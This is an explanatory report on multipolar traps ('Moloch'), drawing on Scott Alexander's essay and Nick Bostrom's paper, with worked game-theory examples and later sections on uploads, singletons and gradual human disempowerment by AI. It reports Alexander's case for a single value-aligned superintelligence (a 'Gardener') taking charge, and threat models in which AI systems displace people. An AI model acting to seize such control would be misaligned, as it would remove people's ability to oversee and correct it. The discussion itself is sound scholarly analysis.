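# Moloch, Multipolar Traps and the Argument for a Gardener Superintelligence

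## The two texts and the ideas they rest on

In a multipolar trap, each of several competitors can gain by sacrificing something of value, so all of them sacrifice it and none ends up ahead. In an arms race, for example, every country pays for more weapons and none is safer. The name Moloch, for the impersonal pressure these traps exert, comes from Scott Alexander's blog essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Alexander argued that this pressure will eventually destroy everything people care about unless a superintelligence that shares human values takes charge and ends the competition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion using evolutionary theory in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004).

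Both men asked roughly the same questions. Does anything we value last if competition rewards whoever gives up the most? If not, must one power rule the world to save it?

### Bostrom's paper and Alexander's essay

Bostrom circulated a draft in May 2001. The paper came out three years later in *Death and Anti-Death*, a collection edited by Charles Tandy for a small press in Palo Alto, and Bostrom kept revising it for some years afterwards. For most of the following two decades he directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* traces his concerns back to the 1990s and to transhumanism, a movement whose members expected technology to transform human biology and society. In the paper, Bostrom thanks the economist Robin Hanson, among others, for comments. Hanson had already begun to work out what an economy of copied minds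 would look like, and is much less worried by it than Bostrom.

The paper is aimed at academic readers and its claims are modest. Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, after Voltaire's optimist Pangloss, that since evolution has led from simple replicators to minds, language and science, it will presumably go on leading somewhere good. His first objection is that the past success may have been luck. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, observers would still find themselves on one of the others, with an unbroken record of progress behind them, so they could infer very little about the odds from that record. The second objection, which takes up the rest of the paper, is that even a reliable trend can turn, though Bostrom says outright that he is not predicting that it will. He wants to replace confidence with agnosticism, and to work out what remedy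 would be needed if the default course were bad.

Alexander, an American psychiatrist writing under a pen name, posted the essay on his blog Slate Star Codex on 30 July 2014. It includes jokes, incantations and a vision on top of a tall building in Las Vegas. One version opens with a list of what he had read that month: Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence*, Allen Ginsberg's poem "Moloch" and Nick Land's "On Gnon". Alexander writes that the three seemed unrelated until he read them together, when they began to look like blind men's reports of the same elephant.

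Most of the argument came from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which is mainly about what might go wrong with advanced AI. Its eleventh chapter returns to the themes of the 2004 paper. A summary in *Superintelligence 18*, from an online reading group, lists minds that outsource more and more of their thinking, minds that lose consciousness because it does not help them earn a living, and the warning that evolution need not mean progress. Alexander had singled out this chapter two weeks before the Moloch essay, in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014). That post quotes Bostrom's description of a society full of economic miracles with nobody present to enjoy them, "A Disneyland with no children." The passage is nearly a rewording of one in the 2004 paper, so the paper's ideas reached the essay through the book, whether or not Alexander knew the paper.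 Alexander also reports arguing with Hanson, who thinks a future of competing digital minds might be fine. He thought hard competition among minds able to edit themselves would strip away love, family, art and hobbies, since none of these is the most productive use of a mind's time.

Alexander took the figure of Moloch from Ginsberg. Moloch is the god of the ancient Near East to whom parents supposedly sacrificed their children, and in the second part of *Howl* (1956) Ginsberg turned him into a portrait of modern civilization, with armies for fingers and skyscraper windows for eyes. Critics often read the poem as an attack on capitalism. Alexander thinks that is a large part of it but too narrow. He reads the poem as an answer to the question of who keeps things the way they are if everybody hates them. In his view nobody does, and the name is useful because speaking of the system as if it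 were a person makes it easier to notice that there is no person to blame or bargain with.

In the essay, Alexander treats Land mostly as an opponent. Land is a British philosopher with little attachment to the human point of view. According to Prospect, he told an older colleague that human experience deserved about as much study as the experience of sea slugs. "Gnon" is a reversed acronym of "Nature and Nature's God" and stands for the natural law that punishes societies for ignoring it. Land advises societies to conform to this law. Alexander accepts much of the description but rejects the advice completely, arguing that a process with no concern for human beings will not reward their obedience.

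People at Bostrom's institute read the essay almost immediately. *Moloch*, a follow-up post by a writer there, urged everyone to read it and said the institute might try to research the idea.

### Ideas from game theory and evolution

Neither text explains its borrowed concepts at length. The one from game theory is the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. It is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own choice. A Nash equilibrium need not be good for anyone. For example, suppose two grocers in a village can each open on Sundays or stay closed. The numbers below show how well each does, counting the value of a free day, with grocer A first.

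| | B stays closed | B opens |
|---|---|---|
| A stays closed | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| A opens | 12, 6 | 8, 8 |

If B stays closed, A gets 10 by closing too and 12 by opening. If B opens, A gets 6 by closing and 8 by opening. So A does better by opening whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both open, both get 8, and both could have had 10. Neither has made a mistake. A promise to close would not help by itself, because each would gain by breaking it. A fine of 3 for Sunday opening would, since opening then yields 9 against 10, or 5 against 6. (Game theorists call this pattern of payoffs the Prisoner's Dilemma.)

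Some games have several equilibria, and a group can settle in a poor one. If a whole village comes to market on Tuesday, a trader gains nothing by turning up alone on Thursday, even if everyone would prefer Thursday. An announcement may be enough to move the market, without a fine, because nobody wants to go back once the others have moved. How much power a remedy needs therefore depends a good deal on the kind of game.

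The evolutionary idea does not require players. Selection happens whenever things copy themselves or grow at different rates and pass on whatever causes the difference. Suppose 99% of the firms in a region, by size, keep a staff choir. Rehearsals cost them a little, so they grow by 2% a year, while the other 1% have no choir and grow by 3%. The firms without choirs make up half the economy after about 470 years and 99% of it after about 940. This can happen without anyone disliking choirs or noticing the change. The firms with choirs keep growing throughout, but their share shrinks because the others grow faster.

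The fitness function is the rule that determines which types multiply. It depends on both nature and society. Bostrom stresses that laws, institutions and other people's attitudes already affect who counts as fit. A tax on firms without choirs, for example, could reverse the result.

Growth of this kind eventually reaches a limit, the Malthusian condition, in which each member of the population has only enough to subsist. It is named after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that the poor could never permanently escape poverty, because in better times more children would survive and need to be fed. The underlying arithmetic, which Bostrom (2009) states in a survey article, is that average income can rise in the long run only if the economy grows faster than the population.

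Suppose 100 people live on an island that yields 1,000 sacks of grain a year, and each person needs one sack a year to live. They start with ten sacks each. If the population doubles every 25 years, each person has five sacks after 25 years, little more than one after 75, and less than one before 100 years have passed. Doubling the harvest would delay the limit by only 25 years, and settling new land would also only delay it if the doubling continued. Bostrom notes that even if a civilization spread into space at the speed of light, its resources would grow only as a power of the time elapsed, which steady doubling eventually exceeds.

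Bostrom attributes the prosperity of the last two centuries, which seems to refute Malthus, to two facts about human beings. People reproduce slowly, and most have no great wish to maximize their offspring. A man who did, for example, would spend his time donating to sperm banks. Human preferences formed in a world without contraception and have not adapted to one with it. On his account, the prosperity depends on this mismatch between people's preferences and their environment, which evolution or technology could remove.

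### Uploads, superintelligence and the singleton

Bostrom has in mind the upload, a mind that runs as software copied from a human brain. Hanson calls it an em, short for emulation. A footnote in Bostrom's paper describes the procedure, which nobody has carried out on a human brain. Researchers would freeze a brain, cut it into slices and scan them at high resolution. Software would then use the scans to map the neurons, their connections and the strength of each connection, and a large enough computer would run a model of the whole.

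The argument applies to artificial intelligences of any sort, because it depends on copying and they are as easy to copy as uploads. A copy does not have to grow up first, and Bostrom thinks a population of uploads might double in days or less. At one doubling a day, a single upload would have more than a billion copies within a month, which is far faster than any economy grows. A state that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and let all of them copy themselves freely would soon be bankrupt, and the decline that took a century on the island could take a few weeks. The later book seems to allow a way out. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 17*, the squeeze comes when new minds draw on a common pool, and societies can avoid it if parents have to endow their offspring from their own wealth.

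A superintelligence is a system far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work. The New Yorker reports that Bostrom draws a comparison with gorillas, which are primates like us but are close to extinction while humans dominate the planet. In the argument, many competing superintelligences would make the race far more intense, while a single one might be strong enough to end it.

That second possibility is an example of a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be a machine, a democratic world republic or something else.

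### The argument in five premises

Put together, the two texts yield one argument.

1. Competition rewards sacrifice. Where it is intense enough, those who give up something valued in return for an advantage win, and the others must follow them or disappear.
2. The present brakes on this process are temporary. Spare resources, slow human reproduction and the like hold it back for now, and advancing technology will weaken them.
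3. What is lost may include consciousness. After leisure, art and love, experience itself could go, if minds without it do the same work more cheaply.
4. No local power can stop it. A country or community that protects what it values will fall behind rivals that do not.
5. One guiding power can. A power with no rivals could afford to protect these things, because it would have nobody to fall behind.

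Neither author holds the five claims in quite this form. Bostrom presents the first three as possibilities that nobody can currently rule out, and the last two as what would follow if those three were true. He treats what anyone should do now as a separate question, since a singleton might reduce some risks and increase others, such as a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime. Alexander drops most of the conditions. He thinks the race is already under way and that people should try to build the power that stops it, which he calls a Gardener.

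Bostrom and Alexander (in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland*) also both thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would end up under some kind of singleton. So for both, a good part of the question was which singleton it would be.

The premises can also fail separately. The danger might be real even if the remedy is wrong, or it might never come, even if the remedy would have worked. The report therefore examines each premise in turn below.

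## What a multipolar trap is

After many examples, Alexander defines a multipolar trap as a competition to get as much as possible of something, X, in which competitors get the chance "to throw some other value under the bus" for more X. Those who take the chance prosper, and those who refuse die out. Eventually everyone's position relative to the others is about the same as before, but everyone is worse off. The process repeats until no other values are left to trade for X.

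A multipolar trap can arise only when competitors are vying for something, can trade something else of value for more of it, and cannot bind one another to refuse the trade. *Moloch*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives an example that meets all three conditions. Scientists compete for grants, and each spends more and more time writing applications to keep up with the others. They end up with no more money than before and less time for research. If they all promised to limit their writing time, each would have a reason to break the promise.

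Changing any one of the conditions would free the scientists from the trap. If the funder had enough money for everybody, there would be no contest. If it chose the winners by lottery, scientists would gain nothing by spending extra hours on writing. If it refused to read past the second page, nobody could break the promise.

### The fish farms

Alexander's favorite example is a polluted lake. He first used it in a critique of libertarianism, which he later reposted as *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017). In the Moloch essay he jokes that the critique's next edition will consist of this example pasted in two hundred times.

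A thousand companies each own a fish farm on the same lake, and in clean water each farm earns $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings, including its own, by $1 a month, so if all thousand pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter stops a farm's waste completely and costs $300 a month to run. If every farm runs a filter, each earns $700 a month.

Then an owner called Steve gets tired of paying for his filter and switches it off. Let k be the number of farms with their filters off. A farm with its filter on earns 700 − k dollars, and a farm with its filter off earns 1,000 − k. Suppose k farms have already switched off and another owner is deciding whether to join them. That owner earns 700 − k with the filter on, but would earn 1,000 − (k + 1), or 999 − k, with it off, because switching off adds one more polluter. The gain is $299 however many other farms have switched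 off.

| Filters off | Each farm with a filter | Each farm without | All farms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – | $700,000 |
| 1 | $699 | $999 | $699,300 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 | $490,000 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 | $420,000 |
| 999 | −$299 | $1 | $700 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 | $0 |

Each time a farm switches off its filter, the farms' total earnings fall by $700, because the owner gains $299 and the other 999 farms lose a dollar each. With his filter off, Steve earns more than he did in the clean lake until 300 farms have switched off, when he is back to $700. After that, even the polluters are worse off than when every farm ran a filter, but switching his back on would still cost Steve $299.

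So Steve asks everyone to sign a Filter Pact. Everyone does except Mike, who makes $999 a month while the others make $699, and the pact fails as the original arrangement did. Dividing the lake into private parcels does not help, since the waste drifts across the boundaries. Alexander's solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anyone without a filter. On these figures, any fine above $299 a month would make using a filter more profitable than going without one.

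In one of the longest replies to the essay, the blogger Artir Kel argues that the farmers can manage without a king. They could sign a court-enforced contract that takes effect only if all thousand sign. Each farmer would then be choosing between $700 with the contract and nothing without it. The last farmer might demand a payment for signing. Kel correctly points out that this would only move money around, since the farms would still earn $700,000 in total, but every farmer has the same reason to try to be last.

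The farmers may not need everybody to run a filter. If m farms run filters and the rest pollute, each of the m earns m − 300 dollars, so any group of more than 300 does better than it would in a fully polluted lake. A group of 500 would make $200 each, but the 500 farms outside it would make $500 each, so everyone would rather be outside. Kel readily admits that the contract needs a court behind it, so both solutions rely on some outside enforcer.

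Alexander's real-world example is the cod fishery off eastern Canada. Fishermen heard warnings that the stock would collapse, but anyone who caught less would only have left more for competitors, so they kept fishing until everyone was out of business. Alexander thinks strict government quotas would have kept the fishery profitable. Canada did set quotas in the years before the collapse, but it set them too high.

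### Fourteen examples of four different problems

The fish farm example does not fit Alexander's own definition well. Steve does not switch off his filter to beat his neighbors, and a neighbor who keeps a filter earns less but does not die out. Kel raises a similar objection to two other examples, the prisoner's dilemma and the dollar auction, asking what value anyone sacrifices in them.

Alexander divides his fourteen examples by how intense the competition is. In ten, he thinks it is strong enough to eliminate anyone who holds out. In the other four, some outside force such as social stigma limits it, so people waste resources but don't sink to bare subsistence. Sorting the examples by what keeps them going is more useful for deciding what to do about them.

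| Kind of problem | Alexander's examples | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Commons problem | Two prisoners; fish farms; corporate welfare; Congress | A penalty larger than the gain from defecting |
| Arms race | Weapons; second incomes; the dollar auction; places that cut taxes to attract business | A limit that binds all the rivals and that each can check |
| Selection | Rats that give up art; sweatshops; farming; cancer | A change in which types multiply, or a barrier against the types that would take over |
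| Stuck convention | Education; science | A switch that everyone expects everyone else to make |

In a commons problem, each person gains a little by doing something that harms the group more than it helps them. Congress is an example because each member wins votes by putting one district's interests ahead of the country's. Alexander cites polls in which 9% of Americans approved of Congress, but 62% of those who could name their own representative approved of that person. His other political example, corporate welfare, is more doubtful. He puts it at around $100 billion a year and says he knows of nobody who supports it on principle. Kel replies that corporations and their employees support it, while most other people have no idea of the scale. If Kel is right, corporate welfare benefits some people at the expense of others, which is different from a commons problem.

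Competitors in an arms race each want to be ahead of the others, so their efforts cancel out. When every family takes a second job to afford a house near a good school, the same families get the same houses at higher prices. The dollar auction is a simplified version. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the runner-up also has to pay their own bid. A bidder who has offered 95 cents and is outbid at a dollar loses 95 cents by stopping, but only five cents by winning at $1.05. The rival then faces the same choice, and in Alexander's account somebody can end up paying $10 for the dollar.

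Alexander illustrates selection with rats on an island that can feed ten thousand of them. Once the island is full, some of each generation must die. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. After enough generations the artists have died out, even if none of them ever chose to give up art. Cancer follows the same process. A cell that puts its resources into copying itself leaves more descendants than its neighbors, until the body dies.

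Stuck conventions are like the Tuesday market, in that nobody wants to move alone. A scientist who adopts stricter statistics gets fewer striking results, and a journal that publishes negative findings looks duller than its rivals. Yet Alexander says each would follow along if all the others switched. (A reader of the essay suggested a cheaper way out, in which scientists praise colleagues who are slightly stricter than average and criticize those who are laxer, so that the standard creeps upwards.)

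Alexander also gives an extreme example of a multipolar trap. In an imaginary country, everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and join in killing anyone who refuses, objects or fails to enforce the rules. Every citizen hates this system but upholds it to avoid being killed.

One can tell a stuck convention from a commons problem by asking what one person would do if everybody else had already changed. In the country of shocks, that person would stop too, so it is a stuck convention, while the lake is a commons problem because that person would switch off the filter and gain $299. Education may be an arms race, even though it resembles a convention in that students seek degrees because employers ask for them. If everyone else gave up on college, a lone graduate might stand out even more than now.

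### When one side simply wins

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, argued that Alexander's essay does not adequately separate two problems. One is that competition sometimes leads to a result that is worse for every participant than another they could have reached. Carlsmith's examples are arms races and a race to colonize space, in which each party wastes resources to go faster and would prefer that they all went slower. Everyone therefore has a reason to want an agreement, though one may be hard to reach.

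At other times one side wins and has no reason to stop. Carlsmith imagines agents with locust-like values, who want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. When they reach a galaxy, they burn it to get to the next one 1% faster. An agent that wanted the galaxy for something, even for making paperclips, would gladly agree to a ban on this. The locusts would refuse, because burning galaxies is what they like doing. (Whether they would really outrun everyone else depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that agents with good values can copy any competitive strategy.)

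The rats that give up art are much more like the locusts than the fish farmers. In a trap as Alexander defines it, every competitor ends up worse off and none gets ahead, but these rats end up with the whole island. A treaty to protect art would leave them with less food and give them nothing they care about. The firms without choirs in the earlier example also grow faster than their competitors and lose nothing they value.

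Some of Alexander's examples may or may not be multipolar traps, depending on what the people involved want. His garment manufacturer would like to pay workers more but cannot, because rivals would undercut the price. If all the manufacturers feel this way, they are like the fish farmers and ought to welcome a minimum wage. Kel suspects that many owners do not care much about their workers, in which case wages are low because the owners want them low, not because they failed to coordinate.

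Selection can also turn one situation into the other. If the owners who dislike paying low wages keep going bankrupt or leaving the trade, the ones who remain will not mind, and nobody left in the industry will want the law. That may be why Alexander treats the two problems as one. The difference still matters, because it suggests that an agreement is easier to get early, while the people who would want it are still competing.

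### Farming as a hard case

Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history. Alexander says that, mistake or not, it spread through competition. Foragers may have lived healthier and more enjoyable lives, but farming peoples were stronger, so everyone took up farming or lost out to those who had.

All three conditions for a trap seem to hold. Tribes competed for land, and a tribe could trade health and leisure for a larger population. No authority could have made every tribe keep foraging.

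The outcome does not match the definition, though, because the farmers gained relative to everyone else, taking most of the world's good land from the foragers. It is also not obvious that all the participants were worse off. A farmer in a crowded valley may well have had a harder life than a forager in an empty one. But foraging could have fed only a small fraction of the people in the crowded valley. Most of them would never have existed without farming, so it is hard to say that the change made them worse off.

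The loss was also not permanent, although Alexander writes that a sacrificed value is "gone forever". People in farming societies now live much longer than foragers did, and nearly all the science he wants to protect came out of such societies. But the recovery took some ten thousand years, so it did little for the people who lived in between.

Kel blames ignorance and violence, arguing that with a balanced diet and no fighting, people could have farmed without damaging their health, which would have been better than foraging forever. This seems to concede much of Alexander's point, because the fighting made farming compulsory. Foragers who wanted to keep foraging but had farmers for neighbors were in a trap. The farmers were not, so the case as a whole looks more like selection between groups than a contest that everyone lost.

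### How selfish the competitors have to be

Kel's general objection is that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish. Kel suggests that niceness can win if the assumed selfishness drops from 100% to 95%, and cites an experiment by Khadjavi and Lange (2013) in which prison inmates played the prisoner's dilemma and many cooperated. Most real dilemmas also repeat, so people have a reputation to lose.

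Kel imagines someone in the country of electric shocks telling their family over dinner that the system is nonsense. Relatives are unlikely to kill each other over it, so the rule loses its force within the family, and the idea then spreads from one group of friends to the next. To escape the trap in the dollar auction, one person only has to explain how the game works. Or the first bidder can offer a cent and sign an enforceable contract to outbid anyone else, and the others will back off.

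The hosts of the podcast Very Bad Wizards similarly asked whether Alexander's idea of human nature ignores the work of Joe Henrich and Robert Frank. Henrich studies how cultures pass on norms of cooperation, and Frank has argued that emotions such as guilt help people keep their promises. But Frank has also written a great deal about wasteful contests for rank, so he would probably side with Alexander on house prices.

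The lake example allows a rough check on the 95%. If each owner values another owner's dollar at five cents, an owner who switches off the filter still gains $299. This costs the other farms $999 in total, but the owner counts that as a loss of only about $50 and so switches it off. For goodwill alone to keep the filters running, the owners would have to value each other's dollars at about thirty cents. Valuing them at five cents might still help indirectly, if it made the owners willing to vote for a fine or to stop speaking to Mike.

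Goodwill helps much less against selection, because selection can eliminate goodwill itself. A rat that goes hungry so that others can make art leaves fewer descendants, so fewer rats inherit its generosity.

Some of Kel's other objections are factual. Kel argues that if places had to keep cutting taxes and regulations to retain business, the whole world would look like Hong Kong by now. Kel cites Wheeler (2001) as evidence against a race to the bottom in air pollution, but also Olney (2013) as some evidence of one in employment protection. On weapons, Kel noted in 2015 that nuclear stockpiles had shrunk and that Canada and Mexico saw no need to arm themselves against the United States. World military spending has risen considerably since then, which weakens the argument.

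Kel does accept education as a real trap and partly accepts science and Congress. Kel also regards the largest cases (uploads that can copy and edit themselves, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals) as unsolved problems, but different ones from polluted lakes and dollar auctions. Kel argues that the small examples make the large ones seem more certain than they are. This criticism is fair, because the fact that people often fail to cooperate over fish does not show that competition will eventually consume everything they value. In Alexander's own example, the lake stops getting worse once all the filters are off, because the owners have nothing else to trade away.

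### Whether the name helps

The lake example supports Alexander's reason for using the name Moloch. People who dislike an outcome tend to look for somebody who wanted it, but none of the farmers wanted the pollution.

But the name "Moloch" can also make several problems look like one. Kel counts at least four: ignorance, irrationality, bad incentives and the flaws of human biology. The Las Vegas casinos that inspired Alexander's vision depend largely on a quirk in how the brain responds to rewards, which gamblers would have even if casinos didn't compete.

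In *meditations on mot*, a dialogue that plays on Alexander's title, Carl says that an ancient Canaanite god whose name begins with M is responsible for almost all our suffering. His friend Allen guesses Moloch, but Carl means Mot, a god of death. If a second god fits so easily, most of the explanation must come from the mechanism behind the name. The writer at Bostrom's institute who wanted to research the idea proposed a duller phrase, something like "how to avoid stable value-losing civilization attractors". This phrase specifies that the bad state has to be stable and that something valuable has to disappear.

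The name also affects what people think the remedy should be. A single enemy seems to call for a single opponent, and Alexander concludes that only another god can kill Moloch. Something that powerful may be necessary against selection, where the winners don't want to stop. But a fine alone would solve the lake problem, and the scientists might need little more than a joint announcement by the leading journals.

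## Four things that slow the race, and whether technology removes them

Alexander asks why, if multipolar traps are as common as he thinks, so many people have weekends, hobbies and more food than they need. He names four things that restrain competition: resources are plentiful for now, human bodies have limits that even a ruthless competitor has to respect, businesses and politicians often win by giving people what they want, and people can coordinate. He counts only coordination as a good reason for hope, because he expects technology to erode the other three restraints.

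Kaj Sotala had already argued part of this in the essay "Technology will destroy human nature". Sotala claimed that various physical limits hold back a race to the bottom for now, but that technology will eventually overcome them. After reading Alexander, Sotala considered turning the essay into a formal paper that also covered the other things that slow the race.

Coordination takes an agreement and some way of enforcing it. Students who shun cheaters are enforcing a rule, much as a school does when it expels them. Technology could strengthen coordination, since the internet helps people find each other and organize. But Alexander thinks coordination works only while the people coordinating hold most of the force, and he expects a superintelligence to hold more than everyone else combined.

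### Spare resources and slow births

Alexander compares the present to the time after a dead whale sinks to the sea floor. The few animals that find it have more food than they can eat. Then others arrive, the fast breeders multiply, and everyone goes hungry again. Hanson calls the current period of plenty the "dream time". While it lasts, people can spend their days on art, philosophy or love without losing everything to competitors who don't.

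Physical limits can make cruelty unprofitable. A slave owner who starves his slaves and keeps them awake gets less work out of them. Alexander cites John Moes, a historian of slavery, who argued that ancient owners often paid their slaves and let them buy their freedom, because threats are a poor way to get skilled work from someone nobody can watch all day. Stimulants that replace sleep and trackers that prevent escape could weaken these limits, and robots that need neither food nor rest would remove them.

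The limit on births matters more to the argument. A woman can have about one baby every nine months, and each child then needs years of care. Alexander's test case is Quiverfull, a Christian movement whose members try to have as many children as possible. Its supporters calculated that if they began as 2% of the population and had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, they would make up half the population within three generations.

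The arithmetic is right. Eight children replace two parents, so the movement quadruples each generation while the rest of the population stays the same size. The table starts with 100 people and counts only the newest generation. Its last column assumes that 80% of the movement's children leave.

| Generation | Quiverfull, if all stay | Everyone else | Quiverfull share | Quiverfull, if 80% leave |
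|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 98 | 2% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 8 | 98 | 8% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 32 | 98 | 25% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 128 | 98 | 57% | 1.0 |

Alexander took the 80% figure from the movement's own literature, where it is the share of very religious children who leave the church as adults. At that rate, only 1.6 of a couple's eight children stay to replace their two parents, so the movement shrinks by a fifth each generation. It would have to keep a quarter of its children to maintain its size. Alexander concludes that Quiverfull families' disadvantage in persuasion outweighs their advantage in births.

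This protection could weaken even without new technology. The children who stay are presumably those inclined to by temperament or upbringing, and if they pass on that inclination, each generation will lose fewer members than the last.

Copying would change the calculation far more. A copy of an upload starts with all the original's values, though it could change its mind later. Suppose a sect of uploads lost four fifths of its members every twenty years, the same rate as in the table. About one in 4,500 would leave each day, which would hardly matter if the sect doubled every day.

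Retention would still matter, because persuasion could speed up too. A rival could make a million copies of its best missionary, or edit its converts' minds directly. An upload that lost its faith might also keep the habit of copying itself. A population might then fill up with minds that want to multiply, even as the beliefs that gave rise to that desire disappear.

Fast copying would also use up the spare resources that technology has created. If the number of uploads doubled every day, doubling the number of computers would delay scarcity by only a day.

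### The coffee plantation

Alexander's remaining brake is that many competitions reward people for serving others. His example is an Ethiopian coffee plantation that sells to Americans and must compete with other plantations to survive. It can't let its coffee get too bad or treat its workers too badly, because the Americans would stop buying and the workers would go elsewhere.

Alexander then weakens these links one at a time. First, suppose the growers discover a pesticide that raises the yield but makes customers ill, and neither the customers nor the government knows. Customers will keep buying coffee that harms them, so the growers use the pesticide. Next, a baby boom leaves five workers competing for every job, so the owner can cut wages and worsen conditions until the workers physically cannot go on. Finally, somebody invents a robot that picks coffee better and more cheaply than a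 person, and the owner dismisses everyone. Some values were never protected. If the plantation stands on the habitat of a rare bird, for example, the workers and customers may have no reason to care.

Stuart Armstrong, the writer at Bostrom's institute who wanted to research the idea, questioned the pesticide story in *Moloch*. He argued that journalists and bloggers could easily publicize that a food makes people ill, and the growers would then lose sales. He added that technological progress tends to produce more such information. A good theory of nutrition, for instance, would let customers reward healthy food much more precisely than they can now. This is a fair objection to the pesticide story, and it could hold in a world of uploads too, provided that lie detection improves faster than methods of deception. But it doesn't help the pickers, who will still be out of work even if everyone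 knows that a robot has replaced them.

Elections are supposed to work like the coffee market, with votes in place of money, but Alexander thinks the link between winning votes and serving voters is just as weak. He believes shorter prison sentences would be good policy, but any politician who supports them risks headlines about the one released prisoner who kills someone. He also expects research on propaganda to keep making persuasion more powerful relative to truth.

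Armstrong answers that it depends on whether politicians can succeed with either appearance or substance, or need both. If enough charm can make up for any policy, competition will favor charm and let policy decay. But if some voters insist on a minimum of competence, politicians can't win them over with charm alone. Armstrong suspects that democracy helps mainly in this second way, by ruling out many terrible options before anyone votes on them.

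The distinction also explains how robots change the plantation. The owner used to need both customers and workers, so neither group could lose everything. Once machines do the picking, the owner needs only customers. This restraint on competition lasts as long as competitors need people, even if they care little about them.

### An economy that does not need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the example of the plantation robot to the whole of society. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. More importantly, these systems have always depended on human work and thought, so they have had to keep people alive, reasonably healthy and willing to take part. The danger of replacing that work and thought with machines is easy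 to miss because nobody has seen these systems run without people.

Their example is also coffee. Customers buy it with money they mostly earn by working. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and payments for labor have made up about 60% for over a century. If AI does the same work for less, that income shrinks, and so does people's influence as customers. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people free to move to others, but AI could take over those as well.

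This can happen without any AI system plotting against people. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision will lose business to one that lets faster, cheaper AI systems decide. Schools and employers will invest less in training people for jobs they expect to disappear, which will make those people easier to replace.

States could change in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and that this need has helped push them toward public education and wider political rights. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies could also spend part of their profits on lobbying, making it harder for people who had lost economic power to regain it through politics.

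The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments, but the economy increasingly serves other purposes and they can no longer direct it. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

The best reply comes from the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), who objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues count only the kind of feedback that makes matters worse. The society they describe slides toward disaster without serious opposition, whereas real societies are full of movements, conflicts and changes of mind. Technology may make something possible, but people still decide whether to do it. Jedlička thinks fear of advanced AI could cause a social upheaval, or "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

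Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues give resistance too small a role, although they do address it, since the lobbying is part of their answer to it. But many forms of resistance work only because somebody needs the people who resist. A strike hurts an employer who cannot replace the strikers, and a mutiny endangers a government that has no other army. A backlash therefore has its best chance early, while people still have this leverage. It may achieve little if it comes after machines have taken over most of the work.

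People might also remain owners. Armstrong imagines an economy in which non-conscious software derived from uploads does the work, while humans and complete uploads own the capital. On this view, a little coordination could turn some of the nightmares into much better outcomes. The idea is not far-fetched, since machines already do much of the work for owners who contribute no labor.

Competition could still erode the owners' position. Suppose one group of companies reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while another pays part of its profits to human owners and grows by 8%. After about 125 years, the second group's size relative to the first will have fallen by 90%. The owners would be far richer than before but with a smaller share of the economy, which is relative disempowerment as the paper describes it. They would be in real danger only if the faster-growing companies could also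 take their property or price them out of what they need. Secure property rights and a tax on the faster companies could prevent that, but both need somebody strong enough to enforce them.

### How close real competition comes to the model

In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the world does not work like the near-perfect competition he thinks people who despair over Moloch are picturing. Economists define perfect competition as a market with many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry, full information and no transport costs. In such a market, the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit, so a seller who spends anything on kindness goes out of business.

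A plantation with unusually good soil can produce a sack of coffee for $90 when the market price is $100. Its owner can spend up to $10 a sack on better wages or on the rare bird without losing money. Rivals cannot force the owner to stop unless they find equally good soil. Most firms, families and countries have some such advantage and can use it for things they value.

Mowshowitz goes through Alexander's fourteen examples and finds that nearly all of them turn out better than the theory predicts. Coffee does not regularly turn out to be poisoned. Local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike. Most people caught in Malthusian traps still had lives outside work, and most cells in most bodies are not cancerous. Mowshowitz concedes the example of Congress, but suggests that luck alone does not explain such consistently good results.

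Bostrom's warning about luck, that observers can find themselves only where life has survived, does not answer this. It could explain why nobody remembers a catastrophe that killed everyone, but not why the coffee is safe, since people in a world of poisoned coffee could still notice it. So Mowshowitz has good evidence that ordinary competition leaves room for much besides winning.

More speculatively, Mowshowitz claims that when people give up something they value, they usually do it to be seen making the sacrifice, and rarely because it is efficient. Mowshowitz acknowledges that this claim still needs an argument. If it is true, much of the loss that Alexander blames on competition comes from a culture that admires sacrifice, and changing what people admire might prevent it.

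Mowshowitz concedes that none of this would help against a superintelligence. It might not help against uploads either, because copying would supply several of the missing conditions for perfect competition. Copies of a worker are identical, and an employer could have one running anywhere in the world within moments and could always order another. Wages would tend toward the cost of running one more copy, and hardly any worker would have the equivalent of good soil. So although the rarity of perfect competition is a strong objection to Alexander's view of the present, it is a weak objection to his view of the future.

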